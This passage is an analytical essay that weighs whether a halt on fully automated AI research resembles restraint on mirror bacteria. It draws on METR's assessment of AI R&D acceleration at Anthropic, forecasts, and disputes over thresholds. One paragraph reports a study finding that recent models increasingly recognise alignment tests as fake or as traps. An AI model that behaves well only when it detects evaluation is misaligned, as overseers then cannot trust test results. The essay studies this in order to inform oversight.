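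Amodei now wants legislation that would let the government stop companies from releasing a model, and also from training it or using it internally. Lifland supports this despite his doubts about the judgments involved, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Such a law could turn one company's promise into a rule that its rivals also had to follow. But it would bind only companies subject to American law, so Sanders and Casar's bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to share information about AI dangers, coordinate on safety and set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

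## Do the lessons carry over to dangerous AI capabilities?

Writers looking for a precedent for restraint in AI tend to choose recombinant DNA. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023), for example, presents the letter asking for a six-month AI pause as a repeat of the biologists' 1974 letter. Mirror life is in one way a closer match, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium or an AI system that designs and trains its own successor without help, whereas the biologists of 1974 could already do the experiments they put off. Hardly anyone seems to have compared AI with mirror life in print, so the arguments for and against the comparison have to come mostly from people who were writing about only one of the two.

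### What the two cases have in common

Some of the people best able to build mirror bacteria or dangerous AI have warned about them. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its products could pose "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down is stronger evidence. The first concern he gave was AI that builds the next generation of AI.

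But Kate Adamala gave up her project when she changed her mind, while Anthropic has only delayed a training run. A company can sincerely warn of a danger and still carry on if it thinks its rivals would be more careless. Outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that has grown used to its own warnings.

The mirror-cell team also learned of dangers it had not known about, which gave it a reason to change its mind that AI developers mostly lack. One member wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that "there was no mechanism in place to caution us" about dangers outside the team's expertise. AI developers have heard about the dangers of their work for years, often from colleagues, so bringing in experts from other fields would probably change fewer minds.

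The comparison is stronger for the choice of a narrow target. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a report carried by Space Daily that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but not a race towards smarter-than-human AI designed to replace people. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria made the same kind of distinction when they defended mirror-image drugs. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the same institute in response to a joint statement by heads of state, Brakel (2026) chose a more specific target and called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

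Advocates in both fields also argue that it is easier to act early. A Carnegie Endowment commentary on mirror life gives the example of six countries agreeing in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. By then the United States had already used two bombs, and many countries wanted to keep the option of having their own. Treaties in 1963 and 1970 limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot".

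### Where AI is different

Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without making a mirror bacterium. In AI, the benefits and dangers are harder to separate, because the training that makes a model useful often makes it dangerous too. A model that gets better at programming can help a hospital with its software, but also help an AI company build a stronger model. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the same trend to bring great benefits in science and healthcare, and possibly a greater risk that people lose control of AI.

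One reply is that developers could restrict what people do with a model rather than what it learns. A company could train a model that is good at AI research and still require people to choose the experiments and approve the results. Patients don't need an AI that builds its successors unsupervised, but they might get some treatments later without one, and a year's delay to a cure would harm them. No patient's treatment depends on creating a mirror bacterium, so B in the threshold rule is much larger for AI, and the danger has to be larger or more likely to justify the same restraint.

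Far more money is committed to AI than to mirror bacteria. The only funded project to build a mirror cell received $4 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 200,000 times as much. By his reading of the filing, "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but a month later it did, for six weeks.

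High cost can make a halt easier to check, since a very large data centre is hard to hide. But high cost doesn't stop the work when the funder wants the result, as with the hydrogen bomb. AI companies would be giving up what their investors are paying for, so a voluntary promise from any of them is less reliable than the same promise from a biologist.

Many of the relevant capabilities also exist already. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its AI agents could pass hours of work to other agents. Stopping all of this would be a moratorium on current work. But Anthropic adds that full recursive self-improvement is not here yet and is "not inevitable", so people could still give it up before it is possible.

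The start of the last step is harder to identify for AI than for mirror bacteria. A mirror cell either grows and divides or it doesn't, but an AI company can automate 40% of its research, then 60%, then 90%. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) looked at the latest evidence and still thought that what counts as AI-driven self-improvement was an open question.

Forecasters have tried to define an end point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term "superhuman AI researcher" for roughly the stage at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. The definition is clear, but an inspector could not use it because no company would run that comparison. A rule could instead depend on whether people still decide which experiments to run and when a new model is ready for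 use. Companies could satisfy that rule on paper by having someone approve everything without reading it.

AI's lack of a clear line is a weaker objection than it seems, because mirror life has a clear line only at the finished organism. Biologists who want a margin of safety before that point still disagree about the mirror ribosome.

### How close is fully automated AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The team did not try those models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *Twice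 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the findings in detail.

This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. It rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

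METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave readers depending on METR's judgment.

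The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

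Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion.) Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

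Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In her simple model, if labour and experiments matter equally, the output of new methods grows with the square root of labour. To develop new methods two to three times as fast, a company would need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

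Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it adds little support because people voted with emoji reactions and may misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had itself criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its previous risk report, citing earlier research that found such surveys poorly calibrated.

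For now, AI mainly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that they now try far more ideas. Employees also described early signs of AI working more independently in parts of model training. Anthropic wrote in November that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and engineers.

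METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

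Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. *Decrypt* reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the report. Google credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Yet at the end of November, *The News International* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. If the October figures are right, Anthropic's acceleration is not yet happening everywhere, and having AI write most of the code is not enough to cause it.

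Biologists have much longer to agree on a rule, since Think Global Health estimates that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away. The latest US policy on dangerous virus research took more than 14 months to write, even though officials had been arguing about such research since 2011. If the US government started writing a rule on automated AI research today and took as long, it would finish in about February 2028. On the shorter forecasts, companies would already be able to automate AI research by then.

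### Could a rule still stop the last step?

Full automation is still the best candidate for a foreclosure in AI. Nobody has achieved it, and banning it would not affect today's medical, scientific and programming tools. Companies could also keep much of the benefit of AI-assisted research, if Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour with people still in charge is even roughly right. They would give up the additional speed that comes from removing the people. That speed is most valuable to a company whose rivals don't give it up, which is an argument for a common rule over separate promises.

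A rule that applied only at the end would leave little margin for error, as Sebastian Oehm warned about mirror life. In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If research is already going several times faster, people may no longer understand what they are approving. Anthropic similarly warned in its filing that it might "lose visibility" of some processes in a way that would be hard for people to understand or control.

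An earlier line could limit how soon a company uses each new model in its own research, as Anthropic is trying with its 14-day wait. This is more disruptive than an early line in mirror biology, because it slows work that companies already do and profit from. However, a company can lengthen or shorten the wait as it learns more about its models, while a laboratory that makes a mirror ribosome cannot take back the method.

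### Revising the estimate

AI developers have far more evidence to learn from than biologists studying mirror life. *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that mirror cells have never existed, and biologists can't make a slightly weaker version to study. AI developers can study today's models, then somewhat stronger ones, and see how the results change. In this respect AI is more like recombinant DNA, where the NIH could relax its rules for the *E. coli* strain K-12 because laboratories already had it.

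This ought to make an AI halt easier to adjust. A regulator could allow one kind of system after good results and tighten the limits on another. But an AI model, unlike a laboratory bacterium, might behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. A study in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a trap. A model's good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it, or its successor, would behave elsewhere.

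Tests of ability have a different problem, because models outgrow them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with less confidence, since models had reached the top of its best tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

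Anthropic's attempt to judge whether it has reached its own threshold shows how much room for argument this leaves. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress, which is reached if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought without much help from AI, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report, so the standard was changing as well as the measurements.

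In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

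METR therefore found that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, after reading METR's later assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

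The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9, but it let Anthropic truthfully place itself on the safer side of its own threshold. A company that does not want to stop can do this with almost any continuous measure by choosing the benchmark, the starting date or the wording.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position then changed in its investor filings. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

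Counting expectations is sensible, since a trend in test scores appears only after the research that produced it, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not publish which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not share the forecasts it had seen. Meeting the threshold also did not trigger an automatic halt. The plans Zinner describes for this stage include recording all critical development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and models. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

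These revisions were mostly about timing. A higher estimate of acceleration means that a dangerous capability may be nearer, but does not by itself show how dangerous it would be, so people who think automated research would be safe can accept everything METR found and still see no reason to stop. For mirror bacteria, scientists agree more closely on the timing and are trying to revise their estimates of the danger.

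The estimate also moved in the opposite direction from what Toby Ord's argument would lead people to expect for most new risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If governments had relaxed a halt because of forecasts like that, they would have had to tighten it again within months, and companies would have had new products to defend.

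Critics of the Barcelona group's reassuring models of mirror life could reply within two months because the models were public, though there was little evidence to go with them. AI companies have far more evidence but share little of it. A company can therefore adjust its own limits quickly, but it can also justify dropping them before outsiders have the figures. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary.

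Wider access would help, and so would changing what triggers action. If Anthropic's policy had required action as soon as crossing the threshold was plausible, the evidence in its private August report would have been enough to require it, and the argument over 1.97 would not have mattered.
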